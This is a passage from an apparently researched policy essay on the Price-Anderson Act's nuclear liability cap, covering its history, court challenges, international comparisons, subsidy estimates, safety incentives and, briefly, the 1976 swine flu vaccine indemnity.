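| 2024 | $158 million | Nothing | 2065 |

*Amounts in the second column leave out the 5% surcharge, which Congress added in 1988.*

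Starting with the 1965 extension, the federal indemnity fell by a dollar for each dollar of cover that private insurers added. By 1975 private insurance had reached $125 million and the indemnity had fallen to $435 million. Victims gained nothing, because the total stayed at $560 million while inflation reduced its value.

Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975) was the turning point because it made reactor owners responsible for one another's accidents. Its full title describes its purpose as the "phaseout of governmental indemnity." The White House's *H.R. 8631* (1975), a file of agency advice to President Gerald Ford, explains that each large reactor would owe up to $5 million after an accident that exhausted the plant's own insurance. These payments would gradually replace the federal money. With $125 million of insurance per site, it would take 87 reactors to replace the government's $435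 million. After that, each new reactor would raise the cap. Ford had vetoed a similar bill in 1974 because of a clause that would have let Congress block the law after he signed it, not because of the insurance plan.

The change cost the owners little at the time, because they had to pay only after a very large accident, and then at most $5 million per reactor. In return, Congress extended their liability cap for ten years. The law also stated for the first time that Congress would review accidents whose damages exceeded the cap.

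The 1988 law raised the maximum premium per reactor from $5 million to $63 million. At the new maximum, 95 reactors would provide about $6 billion, up from $475 million. Congress also limited payments to $10 million per reactor per year so that owners could spread the cost.

In 2005 Congress raised the maximum to $95.8 million and the yearly limit to $15 million, and required the NRC to adjust both for inflation at least every five years. Those adjustments alone have since raised the maximum to $158 million, so in real terms an owner has no more at stake per reactor than in 2005.

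The 2024 extension added almost no new requirements for reactor owners. Congress extended the act by 40 years and raised the liability limit for certain accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion, a change that mainly concerns government contractors. The NRC's next report on whether to keep or change the law isn't due until the end of 2061. Congress can still amend the act at any time, but it gave up the shorter deadlines that used to bring the industry back to seek an extension.

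### Smaller reactors and the old indemnity

For reactors below 100 megawatts, the government still provides much the same indemnity as in 1957. Their owners owe no retrospective premiums. For most designs, they must buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's size and how many people live nearby. The government covers further damage up to a total of no more than $560 million. Congress has never adjusted that total for inflation.

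This matters because some companies plan to build large plants out of small reactors. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale design with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Such a plant could produce 462 megawatts but carry a single insurance policy of at most $74 million, leaving the government to pay up to $486 million after an accident. The owner of a single 462-megawatt reactor would need $500 million of insurance and could owe up to $165.9 million, including the surcharge, for an accident elsewhere.

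Since 2005, somewhat larger modular reactors at the same site have counted as one reactor for retrospective premiums if each is 100 to 300 megawatts and they total no more than 1,300 megawatts. The operator of six 120-megawatt reactors at one site would therefore owe at most $165.9 million, instead of $995.6 million.

The indemnity is also very cheap for small plants. Under the NRC's formula, a reactor that produces 20 megawatts of heat in a thinly populated area needs only $4.5 million of insurance. It pays the government $600 a year for $500 million of cover, and the fee rate hasn't changed since 1957.

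In March 2026 the NRC extended its insurance rules to reactors licensed under Part 53, a new licensing route open to advanced designs. In May it proposed *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which would amend the insurance rules again. The NRC had earlier been studying whether to require more insurance for reactors below 100 megawatts, but in July 2026 the most it could require for them was still $74 million.

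## Whether nuclear firms would have left without the cap

Congress has let the Price-Anderson Act's protection for new nuclear work expire three times since 1957, so there is some record of what firms did without it. Court testimony from the 1970s and other countries' laws also provide evidence. Together, this evidence suggests that suppliers' threats to leave were more credible than utilities' threats.

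### When Congress let the protection lapse

The first lapse ran from August 1, 1987 to August 20, 1988. Reactors that already had cover kept it. But the Department of Energy, which hires companies and universities to run its laboratories and weapons sites, could no longer offer a Price-Anderson indemnity in new contracts. Its contractors had told Congress they would refuse to work without such protection. Three then signed contracts without it, according to Brown, who wrote his history of the act for a group of these contractors.

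On September 18, 1987, the University of California signed contracts to keep running the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. Its old contracts had 12 days left, and the alternative was to close all three. By the end of the year, the engineering company EG&G had renewed its contract for the Nevada Test Site, and Associated Universities had renewed for Brookhaven. But General Electric told the Department of Energy in October that it would not accept a contract to work on power systems fueled by radioactive isotopes.

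The firms that signed still had an indemnity. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law, lets agencies with defense functions promise to pay claims against contractors who do unusually hazardous work. It mostly lacked protection for people other than the contractors. Contractors did not have to waive their defenses against victims, and subcontractors and suppliers had no automatic cover. The House had also passed an extension of the Price-Anderson Act just before the lapse began, so contractors could expect the full protection to return. The three signatures show that contractors had exaggerated their need for the act, but not that they would have worked with no protection.

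Another case in Brown's history comes closer to testing that. The department later paid for safety work on Soviet-designed reactors abroad. The Price-Anderson Act generally did not apply, because the United States did not own the nuclear material, and the department declined to use the 1958 law instead. Without an indemnity from the government, several contractors turned the work down, although they had unusual reasons for caution, since the reactors were foreign and they might have been sued in foreign courts.

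The later lapses affected power plants more directly but are weaker evidence. The NRC could not offer cover to new plants from August 2002 to February 2003, or from the end of 2003 to August 2005. Existing reactors again kept their cover, so only a company about to start a new reactor would have had to decide whether to go ahead without it.

US utilities had stopped ordering reactors long before that. *The Price-Anderson Act — Limited Liability for the Nuclear Industry* (Reitze and Rowe, 1987) noted that no utility had ordered a new plant for seven years, and that utilities had canceled at least 101 orders in the previous 14 years. The act was in force throughout. Since utilities weren't ordering plants even with the cap, the lack of orders during a lapse cannot show that firms needed the cap.

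### What Duke Power's suppliers said

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor organization and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued the plants' owner, Duke Power, and the federal regulator. They asked the court to declare the liability cap unconstitutional. To have standing to sue, they first had to show that the cap had caused them an injury that a court could remedy.

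This was difficult because there had been no accident, so nobody had lost any compensation to the cap. The plaintiffs pointed instead to the harm the plants would do in normal operation, such as warming two lakes and releasing small amounts of radiation. To connect those injuries to the act, they had to show that Duke would probably not build and run the plants without it.

So opponents of nuclear power were arguing that the industry needed its liability shield. Duke had told Congress in 1975 that the act was necessary, but in court it denied that the plaintiffs had standing, and its case would be stronger if the judge believed it would have built the plants anyway.

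Duke's executive vice president, William Lee, testified that the company would try to go ahead without the act and that he would recommend doing so. He also said that several firms had already told him they would not supply Duke's nuclear program without it. His claim about Duke's plans deserves some skepticism because it helped the company's case on standing. The suppliers' refusals hurt that case, so his account of them is more believable, although he could hardly have denied what Duke had already written to Congress.

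That letter described two suppliers. One wanted a contract that would end if the act did not cover the reactor, with Duke paying all the supplier's costs plus a profit. The other made medium-sized equipment that few companies sold, and said it would leave the nuclear business for its other markets if Congress did not renew the act.

In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina quoted similar statements from the 1975 hearings. Ingersoll-Rand said it would have to stop supplying key components without a finite limit on its liability. Fred R. Rippy, Inc., which believed it was the sole supplier of certain tiny reactor parts, said it would probably not bid. Babcock & Wilcox, which built whole reactors, said only that it might have to reconsider its role. An industry group reported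 that some utilities would keep ordering plants without the act, if they could raise the money.

These companies were all asking Congress to renew a law that benefited them. Even the cancellation clauses are weaker evidence than they look, because a supplier gives up little by asking for a clause that pays its costs and a profit if the deal ends. But the differences between the firms are informative because they all wanted the same law. The firmest threats came from companies with small nuclear sales, while the utilities were more willing to continue.

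The trial judge, James McMillan, found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the act, which gave the plaintiffs standing. *Accidents and Bookies* (1977), a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, pointed out that he based this finding largely on what the industry had told Congress in 1956, 1957 and 1975. The finding therefore adds little independent evidence to that testimony.

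### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

McMillan then struck down the cap. He ruled that the limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that it encouraged carelessness, and that victims got nothing in return for the rights they gave up. He also objected that it made accident victims bear costs for the benefit of everyone who used the electricity.

In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse McMillan, though three did not join Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion. Burger accepted that the plaintiffs had standing. He asked only whether McMillan's finding that Duke needed the act was clearly wrong, and concluded that it was not.

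Duke's side also argued that the government might have built the reactors itself if Congress had not passed the act, so the plaintiffs would have suffered the same harm. Burger dismissed this as speculation that had no bearing on standing. But the possibility matters to whether Congress had to accept the firms' terms, since the Gore-Holifield plan had given Congress an alternative.

Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, so the plaintiffs had to show that Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. He thought a cap was a rational way to attract private companies. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, he wrote, but $560 million was acceptable because a larger accident was very unlikely and Congress had committed itself to act if one happened. He cited as a precedent the law Congress passed in 1955 to aid victims of the fertilizer explosion at Texas City eight years earlier.

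Burger also thought the act gave victims a fair substitute for their right to sue. It guaranteed them a fund and required firms to waive their defenses after a large accident. Without the act, a utility or manufacturer might have run out of money long before it paid $560 million.

The plaintiffs answered that if the plants would not exist without the act, neither would the danger, so a compensation fund could not leave the neighbors better off. Burger replied that they had never had a constitutional right to be free of nuclear power, only a right to use whatever tort law provided after an accident. That settles the legal point, but the plaintiffs' economic point still holds. If a firm really would leave without the shield, people who live nearby should compare the fund with having no plant and no risk from one. The fund makes them better off only if the plant would have been built anyway.

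The Court required only that Congress act rationally, and Congress could have rationally relied on the firms' testimony even if the firms were exaggerating. The decision therefore doesn't prove that the industry needed the cap, though some read it that way.

### Unlimited liability in Japan and Germany

Japan has never capped nuclear operators' liability. Its 1961 compensation law made that liability unlimited five years before the country's first commercial reactor started up, and private utilities went on to build dozens of reactors. By 1987 nuclear plants produced a quarter of Japan's electricity, against 15.5% in the United States, according to Reitze and Rowe.

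Germany is a weaker example than it first appears, because utilities decided to build its last reactors while a cap was in place. Brown lists it with Japan, Finland and Switzerland among countries with unlimited liability, but it removed its cap only in 1985, three years after work began on those reactors. Germany does show that owners will keep running finished plants after they lose a cap, as one would expect when they have already spent the money.

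Unlimited liability was also less of a threat than it sounds, because an operator can lose no more than it owns. Japan's law allows the government to help an operator whose liability exceeds its insurance, as the government did after Fukushima. A utility could reasonably have expected the state to step in before a disaster bankrupted it. Japanese and German law both make the operator alone liable to victims, so companies that sell it reactors or pumps do not have to fear victims' lawsuits.

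Japan offered both state backing and protection for suppliers, so its experience cannot show which mattered more. India is a better test, because for 15 years it had a state-owned operator and capped the operator's liability but gave suppliers much less protection.

### India's supplier liability law

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 capped what the operator owed to victims. But once the operator had paid them, it could recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for it. *SHANTI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes this open-ended exposure as a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the market.

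Westinghouse, General Electric's nuclear venture and the French industry all discussed building plants in India after 2010, but none built one. Rosatom, Russia's state-owned supplier, kept building at Kudankulam, where it already had a project. Supplier liability did not deter every vendor, though a state-owned company can take risks that a private one would refuse.

India also barred private companies from owning nuclear plants, which World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* lists as a separate barrier to investment. Foreign vendors could still sell reactors to the state operator, as Rosatom did, so the ban cannot fully explain why the others stayed away. Cost might explain it, since CSIS's *Back in Play*, from a Washington think tank, notes that renewable power with storage is still cheaper than new nuclear power in most cases.

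In December 2025, India replaced its 2010 law with the SHANTI Act, which also repealed the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and ended the state monopoly (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). An operator can now recover only from a supplier whose written contract with it allows this, or from someone who meant to cause the damage.

The operator's liability stayed capped at a low level. According to Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025*, the limits in the bill rise with a reactor's size to about $340 million. For a Westinghouse AP1000, which produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat, the limit would be about $170 million, or roughly 1% of the US cap. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* also criticizes the change for suppliers, arguing that it lets them escape liability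 for accidents caused by defective equipment.

Foreign vendors have shown interest since then. In July 2026 the Naveen Jindal Group, an Indian conglomerate, was talking to Westinghouse and the French company EDF about reactors for a planned 18 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Pioneer's *Naveen Jindal Group in nuclear talks with US, French firms* (2026). IANS's *India, France double down on power sector cooperation* (2026) reported that the Indian and French governments were still discussing French reactors in late September. Press reports through late September describe talks and offers, but no signed reactor contracts.

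It is too early to count this against the suppliers' threat. The government told Parliament in July that it had granted no private licenses because it was still drafting the rules, according to Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). The draft came out in August. Under it, companies would negotiate with reactor vendors after receiving approval in principle, according to The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026). If vendors sign, it will be hard to say how much the liability change mattered, because India opened its market to private owners at the same time.

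| Country and period | Operator's liability capped? | Suppliers protected? | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 1957 | Yes | Yes | Private utilities built plants, then stopped ordering them |
| Japan since 1961 | No | Yes | Private utilities built plants |
| Germany since 1985 | No | Yes | Owners kept running existing plants |
| India, 2010 to 2025 | Yes | Only in part | Western vendors built nothing; Rosatom continued |
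| India since December 2025 | Yes | Yes, unless a contract says otherwise | Vendors in talks |

### A cap for operators or protection for suppliers

Of the firms' threats to leave, the suppliers' is the best supported. A company that sells a few thousand dollars' worth of valves to a nuclear plant could face claims for billions. Because it has other customers, it would lose little by leaving, and it may do so even if it thinks an accident is very unlikely. A utility with a half-built reactor would lose far more. By the mid-1970s some utilities were willing to continue without the act, and Japanese utilities had built plants without a cap.

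But suppliers can be protected without capping the total paid to victims. They need someone else to be responsible for the claims, and channeling can achieve that on its own. Japan channels claims to the operator and leaves the operator's liability unlimited.

US law ties supplier protection to the cap, because the operator's insurance and the industry's pool cover suppliers only up to that amount. If Congress removed only the cap, victims could sue suppliers for damages above that amount. This helps explain why Ingersoll-Rand asked for a finite limit. Congress could have met that concern by making the operator alone liable, without limiting what it owed. Victims of a very large accident could then have claimed the utility's remaining assets, though suppliers would have had less reason to worry about defects.

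Investors are the main difficulty with this alternative. Duke told Congress that investors also needed the act's assurance, and that without it capital would cost more or be harder to find. But shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, so they would probably have asked for a higher return rather than refused to invest. Nuclear power would then have been more expensive, but the extra cost would have reflected a real risk that the cap leaves with the plant's neighbors.

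It is harder to judge whether the utilities would have carried out their original threat in 1957. Most of them said they would not build without protection, and they had no operating record to reassure investors. Japan's experience suggests that unlimited liability need not have stopped them if suppliers were protected and the government was expected to help after a disaster. It does not show that US utilities would have built plants without that backing.

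## Whether the cap weakened nuclear safety

A liability cap leaves part of the cost of a very large accident with the plant's neighbors, which economists regard as a subsidy to the owner. The industry disputes that term. In 2002 Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, told a Senate subcommittee that electricity prices already included the cost of Price-Anderson coverage. Heyes, writing in *Regulation* that winter, replied that this was true only of the coverage the act requires. Owners pay nothing for the risk above the cap, and they benefit every year, just as drivers who never crashed would still benefit if the government paid for their car insurance.

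This subsidy could make plants less safe because it is worth more to a careless owner than to a careful one. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* (1990), a note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, argues that this happened. According to the note, the shield would have done little harm if it had lasted only ten years, but Congress encouraged utilities to build bigger reactors close to cities by extending it. More than seven million people lived within 50 miles of the Zion plant near Chicago, for example. But utilities had other reasons to build near their customers, and the regulator approved the sites. Japan has no cap, yet more than 900,000 people live within 30 kilometers of its Tokai plant.

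### What the cap is worth to an owner

No insurer sells full cover, so its price has to be estimated. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, started from the premiums that owners paid for their first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to these figures to estimate the probability of accidents of every size, then used it to calculate the expected damage above the cap. They valued the cap at $60 million per reactor per year when it was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988.

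Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that this was four to ten times too high. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. In fact the insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. If *q* is the off-site damage in millions of dollars, the corrected curve has to satisfy two conditions as closely as possible:

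*E[min(q, 160)] = 0.28* and *P(q ≥ 10,000) = 0.0000008*.

The first means insurers expect to pay $280,000 per reactor per year, and the second means an accident causing at least $10 billion in damage happens less than once in a million reactor-years. The corrected value of the cap is $13.3 million before 1988 and $2.3 million after.

Even the corrected figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. At the NRC's probability, a $10 billion accident costs only $8,000 a year on average, so nearly all of the $2.3 million must come from accidents of other sizes, which neither the premiums nor the NRC's estimate describes directly. Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied the method to a Canadian reactor with a $10 billion worst case. Making that accident ten times as likely raised the subsidy from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million, a much smaller increase than one would expect.

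The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) estimated the subsidy from engineering studies rather than insurance premiums. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from a simulated release near Philadelphia. It put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. But the accident it describes would do $500 billion of damage and occur three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. The office doesn't explain why the two figures differ by a factor of 40, which is also the number of years it assumes a plant will run.

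| Estimate | Main evidence | Value per reactor-year, cap of $560 million | Value per reactor-year, cap of $7 billion to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Insurance premiums and the NRC's worst case | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, with the insurance terms corrected | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering studies | Not estimated | $0.6 million |

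Besides the misread policy, the estimates differ because insurers' premiums and engineers' estimates imply very different risks. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that premiums at the time implied a 0.9% chance per year of a serious off-site accident at each reactor, at least 30 times the NRC's figure. Either the insurers had very high costs or they thought reactors were much more dangerous than the regulator did. Heyes doubts that the premiums reveal hidden knowledge, because insurers don't know the true odds either. He has called both academic estimates, including his own, unreliable at best.

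The estimates also don't account for the fact that an owner could lose no more than its assets even without a cap. Geoffrey Rothwell made this point himself in a 2002 article, which the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights quotes with approval in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*. Because of this limit, the cap is worth less to the owner than the damage it leaves uncovered.

The cap affects safety only if removing it would change what owners do. In their 1987 paper, Dubin and Rothwell considered a set of control-room and emergency systems that cost early adopters $17 million and cut the chance of an accident by a tenth. At the paper's 3% rate, interest on $17 million is $510,000 a year. If the cap is worth $22 million a year, removing it would make the systems worth another $2.2 million a year to the owner, easily enough to pay for them. If the cap is worth $2.3 million a year, removing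 it would add only $230,000, and on the Congressional Budget Office's figure only $60,000. So on the highest estimate the cap could explain a decision not to buy the systems, but on the other two the owner would need further reasons to buy them even without a cap.

### What an owner still loses

When the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, it pointed out that the utility itself might suffer the largest financial loss in an accident. Less than a year later, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

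The accident cost the liability insurers $71 million. The owner, General Public Utilities, faced a cleanup estimated at $1 billion, about 14 times as much, and lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. It also arranged to borrow up to $412 million to buy replacement power, and state regulators did not let it raise rates to cover that power until May 1980. The undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until October 1985, and the company earned no return on its investment in either unit during that time.

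The cap made no difference in an accident like this one, because off-site damage was far below it. The owner's own potential losses gave it ample reason to prevent a meltdown. But an owner's losses stop growing once it has lost the plant and its business, while damage to the neighbors can keep rising. Heyes says the owner would lose far less than the $100 billion of damage that a worst-case accident could do.

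The cap should therefore matter most for precautions that protect people nearby but not the plant. A filter on a containment vent, for example, does little to save a damaged reactor, but it traps radioactive material that would otherwise reach the public. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended requiring such filters at reactors similar to those at Fukushima, but the commissioners declined to require them.

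Insurers and customers also bear some of the owner's loss. By 1987 owners could buy up to $1 billion of property insurance and a policy that paid for replacement power for two years, starting after the first 26 weeks. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that an owner would recover 80% of its replacement power costs from customers and pay the rest, about $100 million a year. They note that a utility has less reason to prevent an accident when state regulators let it pass on more of the cost. Reitze and Rowe point out that the companies that design and build reactors may have less reason to be careful than the utilities, since they have no plant to lose.

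### Inspectors, insurers and other owners

If owners have too little reason to protect the public, the NRC has to compensate through regulation. It stations inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to close, which costs the owner income even if there has been no accident. But the NRC had serious weaknesses at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. In 1979 it listed 17 unresolved safety issues that affected several plants, and it shut five reactors after finding that key parts might not withstand an earthquake. After the accident it inspected plants more often, stepped up enforcement and wrote rules for emergency planning.

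AIER (2026), a paper from a free-market research institute, makes the opposite complaint, that the act's limit on liability let the NRC set the standards and that the agency's caution led to costly overdesign. Reactors may well be overdesigned, but federal licensing was in place three years before the cap, so the cap can't be the main reason.

The industry responded to Three Mile Island by setting up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in late 1979. Every US company that runs a commercial power reactor belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the members' chief executives but not with the public.

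INPO can't fine or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from other companies. It complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, to little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked there only after the regulator acted.

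Owners also insure one another's plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It pays for damage to reactors and for replacement power, so it has good reason to care how members run their plants, and it considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers damage to the public, also adjusted its premiums for safety in the 1980s and could cut a reactor's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. On an average premium of $800,000, a reactor with the worst record would pay $400,000 a year more than one with the best.

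Retrospective premiums give every owner another reason to care how safely the others operate. Suppose each of 95 reactors has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the whole industry pool. An owner with one reactor would then pay about $150,000 a year on average, but only about $1,600 of that would be due to the risk at its own plant. The owner therefore has far more to gain from strict inspection of every reactor than from improving its own.

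Shared premiums probably weren't why the utilities created INPO, though. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, which was little compared with the value of a reactor. Utilities had more to fear from regulators or the public closing their plants after another Three Mile Island, and they would have feared this even without shared premiums.

Equal premiums also do little to improve an owner's own conduct. In Dubin and Rothwell's 1987 model, a typical owner waits 3.81 years to install the new safety systems when the maximum premium is $5 million. Raising it to $65 million shortens the wait only to 3.58 years. If owners that install the systems then pay 30% less, the wait falls to 1.65 years. A Senate bill in the mid-1980s would have let the NRC charge less for safer reactors, but Congress instead made the premiums much larger and kept them equal.

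All these substitutes can fail together. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had missed the damage for years, despite its financial stake in catching it. Repairs and replacement power cost the company about $600 million. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run for several more weeks. Critics who thought the NRC too weak brought up the case again after Fukushima, according to a summary of reporting by Sullivan (2011) for ProPublica.

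### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had no cap on its liability. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters there. The reactors stood on ground about 10 meters above the sea, but managers asked for more study instead of building defenses. In March 2011 a tsunami about as high as the engineers had calculated flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

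Before the accident, TEPCO had net assets of about 2.5 trillion yen and 120 billion yen of liability cover for the plant. By 2016 the government expected compensation alone to reach 7.9 trillion yen. To keep TEPCO solvent, the state set up a fund that advanced it the money without interest. In 2012 the state also paid 1 trillion yen for control of the company. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities are to repay the advances over decades. This arrangement resembles the US industry pool, but Japan set it up only after the accident. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, values the benefit of one government loan to TEPCO at between $3.6 billion and $8 billion a year.

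Fukushima shows that removing a legal cap isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe. The accident isn't evidence that liability has no effect on care, because TEPCO never had the full cost at stake. Its net worth was less than a third of the compensation bill, so it wasn't able to pay for an accident of that size, and it could expect the government to step in. Its shareholders still lost about nine-tenths of their investment within three months. If the risk of that loss didn't persuade managers to build a seawall, the risk of a larger debt that TEPCO could never pay probably wouldn't have either.

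Courts have also disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers knew enough to act. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. A higher court overturned the order in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami. If the higher court was right, no liability rule would have made them build the wall in time.

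### Penalties for careless contractors

The companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites have even less at stake than reactor owners. They don't own the sites, so they wouldn't lose a plant in an accident. The department's indemnity also covers all their legal liability up to the cap, even if they were grossly negligent. When neighbors of the department's Fernald uranium plant in Ohio sued over pollution, the department paid about $78 million to settle the case.

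In 1985 environmental groups asked Congress to make the department recover its payments from contractors whose negligence caused an accident. That October a department official said the department would not object to recovery in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. By February 1986 the department had reversed its position, warning that these terms were imprecise and might drive contractors away. According to Brown, the contractors argued that courts could hardly tell one degree of negligence from another, so the change would mainly produce more lawsuits.

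Congress came close to adopting the idea. An amendment combining recovery with civil penalties failed on a 21–21 tie in the House Energy Committee in July 1987, and the full House rejected it by 226 to 193 later that month. In March 1988 the Senate voted 53 to 41 to set aside a recovery amendment, even though it would have taken no more than the award fee from a contractor whose gross negligence caused billions of dollars of damage.

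On the same day, senators voted 94 to 0 for a bill that instead penalized contractors for breaking the department's nuclear safety rules. It set civil fines of up to $100,000 a day and strengthened criminal penalties. Congress exempted seven named contractors from the fines for their work at nine laboratories. An earlier version would have allowed fines of up to $10 million after an accident. Several contractors had said they would not be willing to keep working under those terms, and the energy secretary had threatened to recommend a veto. The contractors stayed under the weaker version, which doesn't show whether they would have left under the stronger one.

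Fines can work better than liability when accidents are rare, because the government can impose them before anything goes wrong. Suppose a violation adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $10,000, so a single day's maximum fine is enough to deter it if the department catches and fines more than one violation in ten. This relies entirely on the department's inspectors, who would also have to notice dangers that the department's rules had missed. Liability would have given the contractor a reason to prevent those dangers too, at least up to the amount it could pay.

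### What the safety record can show

The cap has covered every large US power reactor since 1957, so researchers have no uncapped American plants for comparison. They can instead study other changes in what owners stand to lose. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the sale of about half of US reactors to independent power companies, mostly around 2001. The sales moved reactors from regulated prices that covered their owners' costs to market prices, so the new owners lost profits whenever a reactor stopped. She compared changes in safety at sold and unsold reactors, which removes trends common to both groups.

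After reactors were sold, their unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all fell relative to those at other reactors, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, so the declines did not come from running them less. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance to avoid costly shutdowns.

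This result is less secure than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The studies give little support to the fear that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety, but whether the sales made plants safer remains uncertain.

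Neither study tests the cap, which applied equally to both groups of reactors. If Hausman is right, owners respond to the income they lose when a plant shuts, which supports the view that on-site losses encourage care. She warns that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. The incentive is also weaker for an owner about to retire a plant, who has less future income to protect.

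The accident record can't settle the question either. US power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without an accident that exceeded the cap. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time would be about 95%. If the cap had doubled the risk, the chance of having none would still be about 90%. These probabilities are too close for the record to show whether the cap doubled the risk.

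Researchers therefore have to rely on smaller failures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* observes that severe accidents often follow earlier incidents and anomalies, which makes small failures useful evidence. But owners pay for small failures, so they have good reason to prevent them with or without a cap. A plant with few fires and unplanned shutdowns may still be unprepared for a severe accident, for example because its seawall is too low.

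## The 1976 swine flu vaccine indemnity

In the summer of 1976, four vaccine makers and their insurers held up a federal program to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu until the government took over most of their liability. The government had fewer alternatives than it did with nuclear power in 1957, because it wanted the vaccine before winter and nobody else could make it in time.

### From Fort Dix to a national program

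In January 1976 Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and in early February one died after a forced night march. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some had a swine-type virus that was new to most people and resembled the strain that killed about 20 million people in 1918. The Army thought it might have infected as many as 500 recruits. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) traces what followed almost day by day. On March 24 President Gerald Ford proposed vaccinating every American, and by mid-April Congress had provided $135 million. The government would buy the vaccine from Merck, Merrell-National, Parke-Davis and Wyeth, and the states would distribute it.

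Vaccine makers had become more worried about lawsuits since 1974, when a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth over a baby girl who developed polio after a county clinic gave her the company's vaccine. Normally a maker isn't liable for the unavoidable side effects of a properly made vaccine if it warns the doctors who give it. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, but the court held that the company also had to make sure the warning reached the parents, since the clinic did not give patients individual medical advice. The court upheld the award even though experts had testified that the girl probably caught a natural strain of polio. The National Research Council wrote in *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) that a skeptical reader might take this ruling and a similar one in 1977 to mean that makers were liable for any harm a vaccine caused.

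The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) first tried to solve the problem in its purchase contracts, under which the government would take over the duty to warn people about side effects. It couldn't promise to pay all the makers' losses, because federal law bars agencies from making open-ended commitments without approval from Congress. By mid-May three of the four makers had tentatively accepted these terms. Merrell refused to take part unless the government indemnified it for everything except its own negligence. Merrell was the smallest maker, but Neustadt and Fineberg report that HEW was counting on it for a quarter of the vaccine. In June HEW reluctantly asked Congress for an indemnity.

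### How the insurers stopped the program

By then the makers were losing their insurance. Merck's insurer had told it in April that its policy would not cover swine flu vaccine from July 1, and the other makers received similar notices around the start of May. HEW dealt only with the makers, not their insurers, and its officials did not take the threat to withdraw coverage literally. On June 25 the insurers' trade association told the officials that no maker would be able to buy coverage.

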